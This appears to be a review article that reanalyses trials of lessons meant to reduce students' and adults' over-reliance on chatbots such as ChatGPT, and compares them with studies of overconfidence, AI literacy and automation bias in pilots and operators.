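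They randomly assigned 19 of these students to a longer text and 17 to a shorter one. Both texts introduced ChatGPT and its strengths, and the shorter one ended there. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word and gave advice on writing prompts. It described several weaknesses with screenshots of real mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT called the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson a wrestler. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, that it sounds confident when it is wrong, and that its errors are hard to predict. It ended with tips such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

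They then attempted eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for pupils about five years younger. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, generated by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, chose from four others.

Some of ChatGPT's wrong solutions contained obvious errors. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, its solution gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. In a puzzle about four girls' ages, its solution counted 26 and 22 as divisible by five, and 21 students accepted that.

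Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and this difference was significant (p = .025). The lesson increased under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance.

Puppart and Aru do not report d', but their group averages imply a value of about 0.37 for the taught students and 0.73 for the others. The implied acceptance threshold, c, is −0.15 for the taught students and −0.51 for the others, so the taught students were less ready to accept answers. Their lower d' suggests that they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the sample is too small to establish this. The acceptance rate for right answers exceeded the rate for wrong answers by 14 percentage points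 in the taught group and 25 in the other, and this 11-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 25 points.

Students also gained little from rejecting wrong answers. Of the 69 times they did so, they then found the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If that rate was the same in both groups, the taught students solved about 3.2 of the eight puzzles and the untaught students about 3.8.

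### How far the Estonian result can be trusted

The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. Over-reliance was 7 percentage points lower with the lesson, with a 95% confidence interval from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the lesson cut over-reliance by about 28 points, or about half. Detecting a true reduction of 7 points would take about 250 students in each group. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that larger trials are needed but suggest that the effect would probably not be large, although their confidence interval does not rule out a large effect.

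The paper reports a p-value of .236 for over-reliance without saying that it is one-sided. A one-sided test checks only whether the lesson helped, which makes a helpful effect easier to detect. The usual two-sided value is about .47. The p-value for under-reliance is two-sided, so the two are not directly comparable. The conclusion doesn't change, because the effect on over-reliance was not significant even on the more lenient one-sided test.

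The excluded students are a bigger problem. Of the 42 students who finished the questionnaire, the researchers removed five for reading the intervention text in under 30 seconds. Removing people who skipped the lesson is reasonable, but the wording suggests that this rule applied only to the taught group. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable by spreading hasty students across both, so removing them from only one would leave that group more careful, on average, than the other.

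Students who rush probably accept more answers of every kind. Removing them would then make the lesson appear to reduce over-reliance more, and increase under-reliance more, than it did. If all five removed students were in the taught group and rejected right answers as often as the untaught students did, including them would shrink the difference in under-reliance from 18 points to 14 and raise its p-value to about .06. If they had accepted every right answer, the difference would be 10 points and far from significant.

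Another difficulty is that students who rejected a right answer from ChatGPT could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers removed rejected answers from the list of options. They did this so that students could not automatically say no, solve the puzzle and then pick the same answer. Some students may have said no because they wanted to work the puzzle out for themselves, which the longer text encouraged by ending with a reminder that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking". In ordinary use, such a student might reach the same answer as the chatbot and lose only a few minutes, but the experiment counted the rejection as under-reliance. A student who solved a puzzle and found the solution missing from the list could also work out that ChatGPT had been right, and might trust it more on the next puzzle.

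The under-reliance result also depends heavily on two of the four puzzles that ChatGPT answered correctly. These two account for 31 of the 41 rejections of right answers. One was about a lion hidden in one of three rooms, and the other asked how many ways someone could choose two non-consecutive training days. The lesson may have made students doubt ChatGPT on problems they found confusing, rather than on right answers in general.

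Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They consider whether seeing a machine's mistakes puts people off its advice altogether, but think this should have reduced over-reliance too. Their data don't rule out such general scepticism, however. If the taught students discriminated exactly as well as the untaught ones and were simply stricter about accepting answers, a threshold strict enough to explain the right answers they rejected would lower their acceptance of wrong answers to about 35%. That is well below the 48.7% observed but inside the confidence interval.

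Decision times fit this too. Students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). Slower students may have been more suspicious, or less sure of the maths, without being better at spotting errors.

### A two-hour workshop in France

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a much longer lesson built around practice. The final sample was 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school, of whom 76 attended the workshop and 40 did the same exercises without it.

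The workshop covered how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent reply can still be wrong. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot replies, and pupils worked in small groups on activities unrelated to the later science exercises. For each activity, they received a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory reply. They then tried it, judged the result, and either revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

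Two days later, every pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Three exercises came with a well-specified prompt containing the information the chatbot needed. The other three came with an underspecified prompt that left out something important and was likely to produce a generic or incomplete reply. The researchers didn't tell pupils about this difference. They printed the exercises on paper so that pupils couldn't paste the whole problem into the chatbot.

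Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group (p = .022). They also accepted slightly fewer well-specified prompts, 74.4% compared with 79.2%, but this difference was not significant. The workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt (p = .228), so these results don't show that it made pupils selective, even though only the first difference was significant.

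The researchers also calculated d' and got the same result. It averaged 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other group (p = .150). The difference of 0.25 has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the workshop may have improved discrimination considerably or not at all.

Clerc and colleagues also report that response bias did not differ between the groups, but this does not rule out general scepticism. They measured bias with β, which by its standard definition equals *e* to the power of c × d', so a change in discrimination (d') can hide a change in the threshold (c). The group acceptance rates give a β of about 0.8 for both groups, but c is −0.62 for the comparison group and −0.35 for the workshop group. The workshop group was therefore less ready to accept prompts, which agrees with the researchers' finding that it accepted fewer of them overall.

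The clearest effect was on follow-up questions. After accepting an underspecified prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils (p < .001). In the workshop group, pupils who followed up more often also gave better final answers. The comparison covers only underspecified prompts, so it can't show whether pupils had learned to follow up when a reply was inadequate or just to ask another question out of habit.

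The workshop group scored slightly higher on final answers, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for the other group. The researchers' test, which compares pupils' ranks, gave a p-value of .040, while an ordinary comparison of the two averages gives about .10. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time.

### Prompts are not answers

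The 51.5% and 66.7% in the French trial refer to questions put to the chatbot, not to its answers, so they are not rates of over-reliance. A pupil who rejects an underspecified prompt has noticed that the chatbot lacks some information. This is useful and may prevent a poor reply, but it is different from noticing that a reply is false, since even a well-specified question can produce an invented date.

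The trial's best evidence on reliance comes from pupils' judgements of the chatbot's replies. Pupils in both groups were more likely to judge a reply correct when it came from a well-specified prompt, and this difference was significantly larger in the workshop group (p = .012). If well-specified prompts produced better replies, as the researchers' checks indicate, the workshop group was better at telling adequate replies from inadequate ones.

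This result also has weaknesses. The analysis uses the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of each reply. It includes only the exercises in which pupils accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop changed how often they did that. The workshop pupils who still accepted an underspecified prompt may therefore have differed from the larger share of untaught pupils who accepted one. Most bad replies were incomplete rather than false, so the result may not extend to confident errors like those the Estonian students faced.

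### Classes, absences and chance

The French researchers could not assign pupils to groups at random. The timetable determined which whole classes attended the workshop. Before it, the two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI, but the researchers did not test them on science or on judging prompts. The workshop group may already have been better at both.

Assigning whole classes also makes the results less certain than the p-values suggest. Pupils in a class share teachers, lessons and friends, so they tend to resemble one another, and 20 pupils from one class provide less information than 20 pupils from 20 classes. The usual correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by the design effect:

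design effect = 1 + (pupils per class − 1) × intraclass correlation

Clerc and colleagues clustered their standard errors by student, to account for each pupil completing several exercises, but did not adjust for classes. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between classes. With 20 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.05, a modest figure, the design effect is 1.95, and standard errors grow by 40%. The p-value for underspecified prompts would then rise from .022 to about .10, while the p-value for follow-up questions would stay below .01. The follow-up result is therefore much safer, although 116 pupils would fill only about six such classes, too few for the correction to be reliable.

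Absences may have biased the comparison further. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop, more than a fifth of those taught, missed the exercises because of scheduling at the end of the school year. Pupils in the workshop group had to be present twice, two days apart, while those in the other group had to be present only once. If pupils with good attendance are also more diligent, the workshop group would do better even if the workshop had taught them nothing. The researchers excluded another 19 pupils who didn't finish all six exercises, and don't say how many came from each group.

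Clerc and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also say that controlled evidence from schools is limited and that many existing studies are small, exploratory or without a comparison group.

### What the two lessons had in common

The table uses the same calculation for both trials. In the Estonian trial, the good option is a right answer and the bad option is a wrong one. In the French trial, the good option is a well-specified prompt and the bad option is an underspecified one.

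| | Good option accepted | Bad option accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, short text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonia, longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

The d' and c values come from the group percentages, so the French values differ from the averages of individual pupils' scores that Clerc and colleagues report.

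Both lessons made students less willing to accept answers. The threshold for acceptance rose by similar amounts, 0.36 in Estonia and 0.27 in France. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell in one trial and rose in the other, but neither change is distinguishable from chance. Both trials therefore show an increase in general scepticism, while the only evidence of better judgement comes from the French pupils' ratings of replies.

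### Studies of adults in which a short text helped

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier experiments in which reading had helped. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a machine-learning model when it is applied to data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru report that a short text warning people that the model performs worse on such data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also report that a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students (Morrill and Noetel, 2023).

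Other experiments with adults had mixed results. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing*, which showed people that AI advice can be wrong, improved reliance among people who had overrated their own ability at the task, but could make it worse among those who had underrated themselves. An average over both groups can hide these opposite effects. Chen and colleagues tested several short videos, none of which changed overall reliance on a fictitious chatbot.

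Learning about AI can also make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment with programmers, cites a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. Because the AI in that study seldom gave bad advice, delegating more was mostly sensible, but the study can't show whether the same readers would have recognised a bad recommendation. The planned experiment would vary the quality of the advice. The researchers expect people who know more about AI to take less of the bad advice and return more readily to good advice afterwards.

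### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. The Estonian confidence interval includes a 27-point drop in over-reliance, so a text as helpful as those in the earlier experiments could easily have produced this result. The increase in under-reliance is harder to reconcile with Morrill and Noetel, whose text reduced under-reliance, but the increase depends on the excluded students and on two puzzles.

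The content of the lessons probably matters too. In Chiang and Yin's study, people read about the conditions under which the model did worse, while the Estonian students read that errors are unpredictable. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2024, but it gave students no reason to doubt the answer to one puzzle more than another. The warning about maths and logic didn't either, because it applied to all eight puzzles.

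Students can choose which answers to check more effectively if they know when a chatbot tends to be wrong. Suppose it is right on 57 of 60 familiar questions and on 20 of 40 unfamiliar ones. A student who knows only that it is wrong 23% of the time can become more suspicious of its answers in general, but can't tell which ones to check. A student who knows where the errors are concentrated can accept every familiar answer and check every unfamiliar one. That student accepts 74% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones without checking, a d' of about 1.8, even if they can't judge any answer on its merits. This works only if students can tell which questions are unfamiliar to the chatbot, which is easier in an experiment with two clearly different sets of data than in a history essay.

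Students also need a way to act on their doubts. Finding the error in a Kangaroo puzzle solution takes most of the work of solving the puzzle, and students who rejected a wrong solution usually failed to do this. The text recommended rewording the question and asking for the reasoning, but the students couldn't do either because they were looking at a screenshot. The French pupils could rewrite the prompt or question the reply, and had practised doing both.

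One of the French results supports this explanation. Untaught pupils scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a well-specified prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Pupils from the workshop scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced one. The workshop may have made rejecting a good prompt less harmful to pupils' scores, because they had learned to write a reasonable replacement.

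The Estonian text may also have had a limited effect because, as Puppart and Aru suggest, students may already have known about ChatGPT's limitations. Students who had read about its limitations and risks rated how much better informed they felt about them at 2.95 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.77 for those who had not. By late 2024, many 18-year-olds probably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. By contrast, the participants in Chiang and Yin's experiment were learning something specific about a model they had not used before.

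Two hours of practice may work better than four minutes of reading, but the trials cannot establish this because they also differ in the students' age, the subject, the freedom to question the chatbot and, most importantly, the outcome measured. The French pupils did not have to decide whether to accept a confidently stated but entirely wrong solution, so nobody knows whether the workshop would have helped them reject the answer that an object weighed minus 200 grams.

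## Do lessons raise confidence more than judgement?

A lesson about chatbots can change how pupils see their own abilities as well as how they see the chatbot. A pupil who has just learned that a chatbot predicts words may feel ready to catch its mistakes, and so check fewer answers. If the pupil's confidence has grown more than their judgement, the lesson could do harm.

A school trial by Xiao and colleagues fits the worry that lessons raise confidence more than judgement. After a prompting module, pupils rated their knowledge of how to use AI more highly, but their test scores did not change. That rating reflects only one of three kinds of confidence, and researchers have to compare each kind with something different.

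| Confidence in | Example of a question | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One's knowledge of AI | How well could you explain how developers train a chatbot? | A test of that knowledge |
| An answer | How likely is this answer to be right? | Whether the answer is right |
| One's ability to spot errors | If a chatbot gives you ten wrong answers, how many will you catch? | How many wrong answers the person catches, and how many right ones they reject |

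Suppose a pupil expects to catch six of ten wrong answers but catches four. After a lesson, the pupil expects to catch nine and catches five. The pupil now catches one more wrong answer, but overestimates their performance by four answers instead of two. A pupil who expects to notice nearly every error has little reason to look anything up.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how a thing works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. After learning to use a seven-point scale, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's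 explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at first.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People who can't name a capital usually notice at once. A missing step in an explanation is harder to notice, especially for someone who has seen the device work many times.

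*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. A pupil who has learned only how to get useful replies from a chatbot may therefore feel that they understand how it produces them.

An explanation may strengthen a learner's feeling of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. They assume that understanding what happens means understanding why it happens. For example, "it predicts the next word" can feel like a complete explanation of a language model. It is true and easy to repeat, but a pupil who can repeat it may not know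 why prediction produces both a correct account of photosynthesis and an invented birthday.

This evidence doesn't prove that chatbot lessons inflate confidence. Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overrate their understanding before they explain something, but they didn't show that a short lesson makes the overrating worse. Teachers could test this by having pupils rate their understanding before a lesson, after it, and again after writing down why a chatbot gets some facts right and others wrong. If the ratings rose after the lesson and fell back after the writing, much of the apparent gain in understanding was probably an illusion. The last rating would be the most useful, though a course that lowered it might still have taught pupils a great deal about what they didn't know.

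### How well people judge their work with ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on confidence in answers comes from adults. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how well people using ChatGPT judged their own performance.

In the first study, 246 adults in the United States worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open next to each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many problems they had answered correctly.

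They solved 12.98 on average. An earlier sample of 3,543 people, who had worked on the same problems without AI, averaged 9.45. But the participants with ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.50. They were therefore about three and a half points better than the earlier sample and overestimated their own scores by another three and a half. (The paper's abstract rounds the first figure to three and the second to four.)

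Much of this misplaced confidence was probably in ChatGPT. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Before seeing any of the problems, they expected to solve about 16 with its help. Afterwards, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

Their confidence in individual answers was not much more informative. It averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person are picked at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the usual normal-distribution assumptions, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.4, which measures how well people could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. That is a different decision from accepting or rejecting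 a chatbot's answer, but people did similarly poorly at it.

The second study had 452 participants, 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without. Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates, in case people in the first study had not bothered to keep track.

| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
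| Without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

The bonus did not eliminate the overestimate, and people without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by just as much. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups. The title of Aalto University's statement about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore too strong. The first study found more overestimation than in the older sample, but the second recruited both groups for the same experiment and found no clear difference between them.

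ChatGPT did change who overestimated. Without AI, weak performers tend to overestimate their scores and strong performers to underestimate them, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled it with two equations:

expected share solved = Φ(skill)

expected share the person thinks they solved = Φ((skill + b) ÷ σ)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share. The bias, b, raises everyone's estimates, while a σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so they follow skill less closely. In the first study, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78 without ChatGPT, compared with 0.45 and 1.01 with it. These values imply that someone who solves five problems will think they solved about eight, with or without ChatGPT. Someone who solves 17 will think they solved about 15 without ChatGPT, but between 18 and 19 with it. Strong performers who used ChatGPT therefore overestimated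 themselves too.

### Why the link with AI literacy says little about lessons

Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own scores less accurately. The researchers measured literacy with the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), whose 31 items cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Participants rated themselves on every item, so the scale measures what they believed they knew.

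Only technical understanding was clearly related to overestimation in both studies, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. The first study's correlation means that people who rated their technical understanding one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by roughly 4.3 problems, compared with 2.7 for those one standard deviation below. The relationship explains about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Critical appraisal had a weaker link, significant only in the second study, and practical application had no significant link in either.

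In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding more highly were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21). This is closer to a failure of judgement than overestimating one's score is, but the corresponding correlation in the first study was only −0.10 and not significant.

Some people may overestimate their scores simply because they rate themselves generously on everything. They would also rate their AI literacy highly, so literacy ratings and score estimates would be correlated even if knowledge of AI affected neither. The results fit this explanation, because people's self-rated technical understanding was correlated with higher score estimates but not with the number of problems they solved. Enthusiasm for AI could have a similar effect by leading people both to read about the technology and to expect too much of it.

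Fernandes and colleagues gave the questionnaire only to people who used ChatGPT. Giving it to people who worked without ChatGPT would have helped show whether the overestimation was related to AI. If those with high self-ratings overestimated their scores without ChatGPT too, the cause would be general overconfidence.

The main limitation is that nobody in either study took a lesson. To find out what a lesson does, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take it and compare them with people who did not. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI literacy may be very technical and is "not really helping people actually interact fruitfully with AI systems". That may be true, but the study can't establish it because it didn't measure teaching or test what participants knew. The paper lists self-reported literacy as a limitation and notes that people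 who know little may overrate their expertise.

### Tested knowledge and the wish to use AI

The results look quite different when researchers test people's AI literacy instead of asking them to rate their own. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which generally found that people who know more about AI are less keen to use it. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 insurance executives the researchers surveyed.

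The study closest to school was done in a university laboratory, where 234 undergraduates, aged 19 on average, answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI. They then saw a page written by ChatGPT and rated how far they would use such a program for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). On average, ratings were 0.05 points lower for each extra correct answer, or 0.4 points lower for eight more. More than 40% of the students failed a check that they were reading the questions carefully, but the result was still statistically significant when they were excluded.

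Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People with lower scores agreed more often that AI seems magical or like wizardry, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater interest. In a study of 1,000 adults, those with lower scores rated AI's abilities lower and feared its effects on humanity more, but were more open to using it. A student can therefore be eager to use a chatbot without being especially confident that its answers are right.

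In the last study, the pattern also depended on the task. People with lower scores were more willing to let AI do work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people with higher scores were more willing to use it for tasks such as checking facts and sources. Much of what pupils ask chatbots is factual, so the study's main result may not apply to those questions.

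For chatbots, some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. In one of the seven studies, 401 adults reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, and their answers were averaged across tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data for each tool separately. For tools such as image generators and health apps, each standard deviation increase in literacy was associated with about a third lower odds of ever having used the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, there was no significant relationship after adjusting for age, income and several other characteristics. The relationship became significant (p = .010) with the original study's adjustments, so the result for chatbots depends on which adjustments are used.

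Fernandes and colleagues and Tully and colleagues measured different outcomes as well as different kinds of literacy, so their results don't show that real knowledge makes people cautious while imagined knowledge makes them overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they had solved, while Tully and colleagues asked how willing they were to use AI. A person can be reluctant to let AI write an essay and still overrate their score on a logic test. Tully and colleagues also measured existing knowledge instead of teaching anyone, and they leave the effect of AI literacy courses to future research.

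### How much students use a chatbot, and how

Confidence and knowledge may influence different parts of students' behaviour. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and interviewed 14. "Reliance" here means habitually using AI for writing, not accepting a particular answer. The four types differ in how much control students keep over the ideas in their work and how critically they evaluate the AI's writing.

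Hossain classed 34.3% of the students as strategic, 30.9% as instrumental, 30.4% as dialogic and 4.5% as dependent. Strategic users are deliberate and critical. They might have a chatbot check the coherence of a paragraph they have already drafted. Dependent users let the program do their thinking. There were only about 17 of them, too few for firm conclusions.

AI literacy predicted which type a student belonged to. Students' beliefs, such as whether they expected to use AI successfully and thought it worthwhile, instead predicted how intensively they relied on it. If these relationships are causal, a course that raised confidence without improving knowledge would lead students to use chatbots more, but not more carefully. A survey at one point in time can't show causation. For instance, students who already write carefully may learn more about AI because they check what it produces.

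In the same study, strategic users scored lowest on the measures of writing outcomes. Hossain argues that this is because they did more of the work themselves, while the questionnaire measured what students had achieved by using AI. Evaluators of a school course could similarly mistake confident, frequent use for AI literacy.

### Warnings that lowered trust but not overall confidence

A randomised experiment comes closer to testing how information affects confidence. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned 500 American adults to one of five groups. The comparison group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing either general or health-specific risks of language models, each with an example of a faulty reply to a health question. Two of these four groups also read about how language models work. Everyone then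 saw the same five conversations about health.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. People's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions did not differ significantly, averaging 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them.

This result is evidence against the simple claim that explanations inflate confidence. Adding an explanation of how the models work had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their decisions. The estimated effect was −0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.14, which rules out all but a small increase. The experiment did not measure whether people felt they understood language models better afterwards, so the explanation could still have raised their confidence in their understanding.

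The cards affected people differently depending on how much they knew at the start, which the average does not show. Participants first answered two test questions, one about what a language model is and one about how to treat the information it provides. In the comparison group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The fitted models imply that among people who got neither question right, the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points and confidence by about 0.6. Among those who got both right, trust fell by only 0.1 points and confidence rose by about 0.3.

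Zhou and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with language models. Unlike the test, this self-rating did not significantly predict how people responded to the cards. The comparison favours testing people over asking them, but it is not decisive, because one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The test was also crude, with only two questions. The researchers tried at least ten such interactions. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the one between tested literacy and confidence (p = .001) would remain significant, but the one between tested literacy and trust (p = .033) would not.

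A fall in confidence among people who knew little could be an improvement if they had been overconfident. The experiment can't show this, because participants never had to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their written comments suggest many would not have known how to act on the warnings. They often said people should verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how.

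### Does instruction only build confidence?

The best evidence that lessons raise confidence more than judgement comes from LLMimic, a game in which adults play a language model in training. Players rated their own ability to explain AI training higher than the comparison group rated theirs. Fan and colleagues assigned people at random, so the game must have caused most of that difference. Yet the players' judgement apparently did not improve. Xiao and colleagues' pupils showed a similar pattern, although that trial had no comparison group. The illusion of explanatory depth could plausibly explain both results.

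But a higher self-rating may be accurate. LLMimic players had just worked through the stages of training, and many could probably explain them better than the comparison group, though Fan and colleagues did not test this. People can also learn from short lessons, as they did from Shtulman and Young's seven-minute science tutorials. The large average effect of AI courses can't settle the question, because it does not separate test results from self-ratings.

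The randomised trials also provide little evidence that teaching makes people more confident in chatbots. Zhou and colleagues' cards lowered trust, and Puppart and Aru's text made Estonian students reject more correct answers, though they felt barely better informed than the other group. If those students were overconfident, it may have been in their ability to find the chatbot's mistakes. Students who are too sure they can spot errors can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones.

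The causal evidence therefore supports only the claim that teaching can raise people's ratings of their own knowledge, and can make them warier, without a demonstrated improvement in their judgement. The studies that link literacy with overconfidence, eagerness or careful use compare people who already differed, so they can't show what a course would do. No trial described here asked pupils how many errors they expected to catch and then counted how many they caught. Adding that question to an experiment like the Estonian one would take a minute and would show whether a lesson had made students overestimate their own judgement.

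## Has training reduced automation bias in pilots, operators and doctors?

Pilots and plant operators were taking advice from machines decades before pupils began using chatbots. Psychologists noticed that people tend to follow such advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, a tendency they call automation bias. They have tried several kinds of training against it. Some training has reduced particular errors, mostly the ones it addressed directly, but none has eliminated the bias.

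There is less evidence about professionals than this history suggests. In the classic training experiments, university students flew simulated aircraft, ran simulated machinery or searched photographs for hidden soldiers. Recent trials recruited practising doctors, but all the doctors had already taken an AI course, so the trials had no untrained group for comparison.

### Commission and omission errors

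People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fuel leak because no alarm sounded.

Accepting a false date from a chatbot is a commission error, the kind that "over-reliance" usually refers to. Leaving a major cause out of a history essay because the chatbot never mentioned it is closer to an omission error. The Estonian trial could measure only commission errors, because its students always had a complete ChatGPT solution to accept or reject.

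An experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that an automated aid can cause omission errors beyond those due to ordinary inattention. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.

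The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these on average. They had the relevant knowledge. Everyone with the aid remembered afterwards that the gauges and the map were always accurate, and all but three of the 40 said that the aid was fallible. They also underestimated its reliability, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

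Attention and effort explain this better than ignorance does. The joystick needed constant attention, and because the aid announced problems, students rarely needed to look at the gauges. Anyone who stopped looking couldn't see when the aid was wrong. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often, but suspicion may have led them to check more, or checking more may have led them to notice more of its mistakes.

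In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on errors and on complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. They concluded that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices.

Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (88.7) than those who worked alone (83.7). Good training would have to reduce the errors without losing this benefit.

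### Warning people about the bias

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether training could reduce automation bias. It used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Each crew received one of three kinds of training, and the results are in Skitka's NASA report.

| Training | What students learned about the aid | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
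|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | They could check its instructions against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Verification | They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| Bias briefing | They must check every instruction, because people over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error, which the trainer explained | 2.59 |

The briefing cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Ordering students to check had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and this made no difference. This is discouraging for school courses that rely on the rule "always verify", such as the one in Charleston.

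The evidence for the briefing is weaker than the report suggests. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, but its averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8. The printed figure is close to the mean square between groups, which is used to calculate F, so the report may have printed that number by mistake. With the lower F, the briefing still differs significantly from ordinary training, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 errors, but it does not differ significantly from the order to check, contrary to the report. The second comparison matters most for teachers, because students in both groups had to check everything and only one group learned about the bias.

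None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense if attention is the problem. A wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind a student of the briefing, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event, so students have to watch the gauges throughout the flight.

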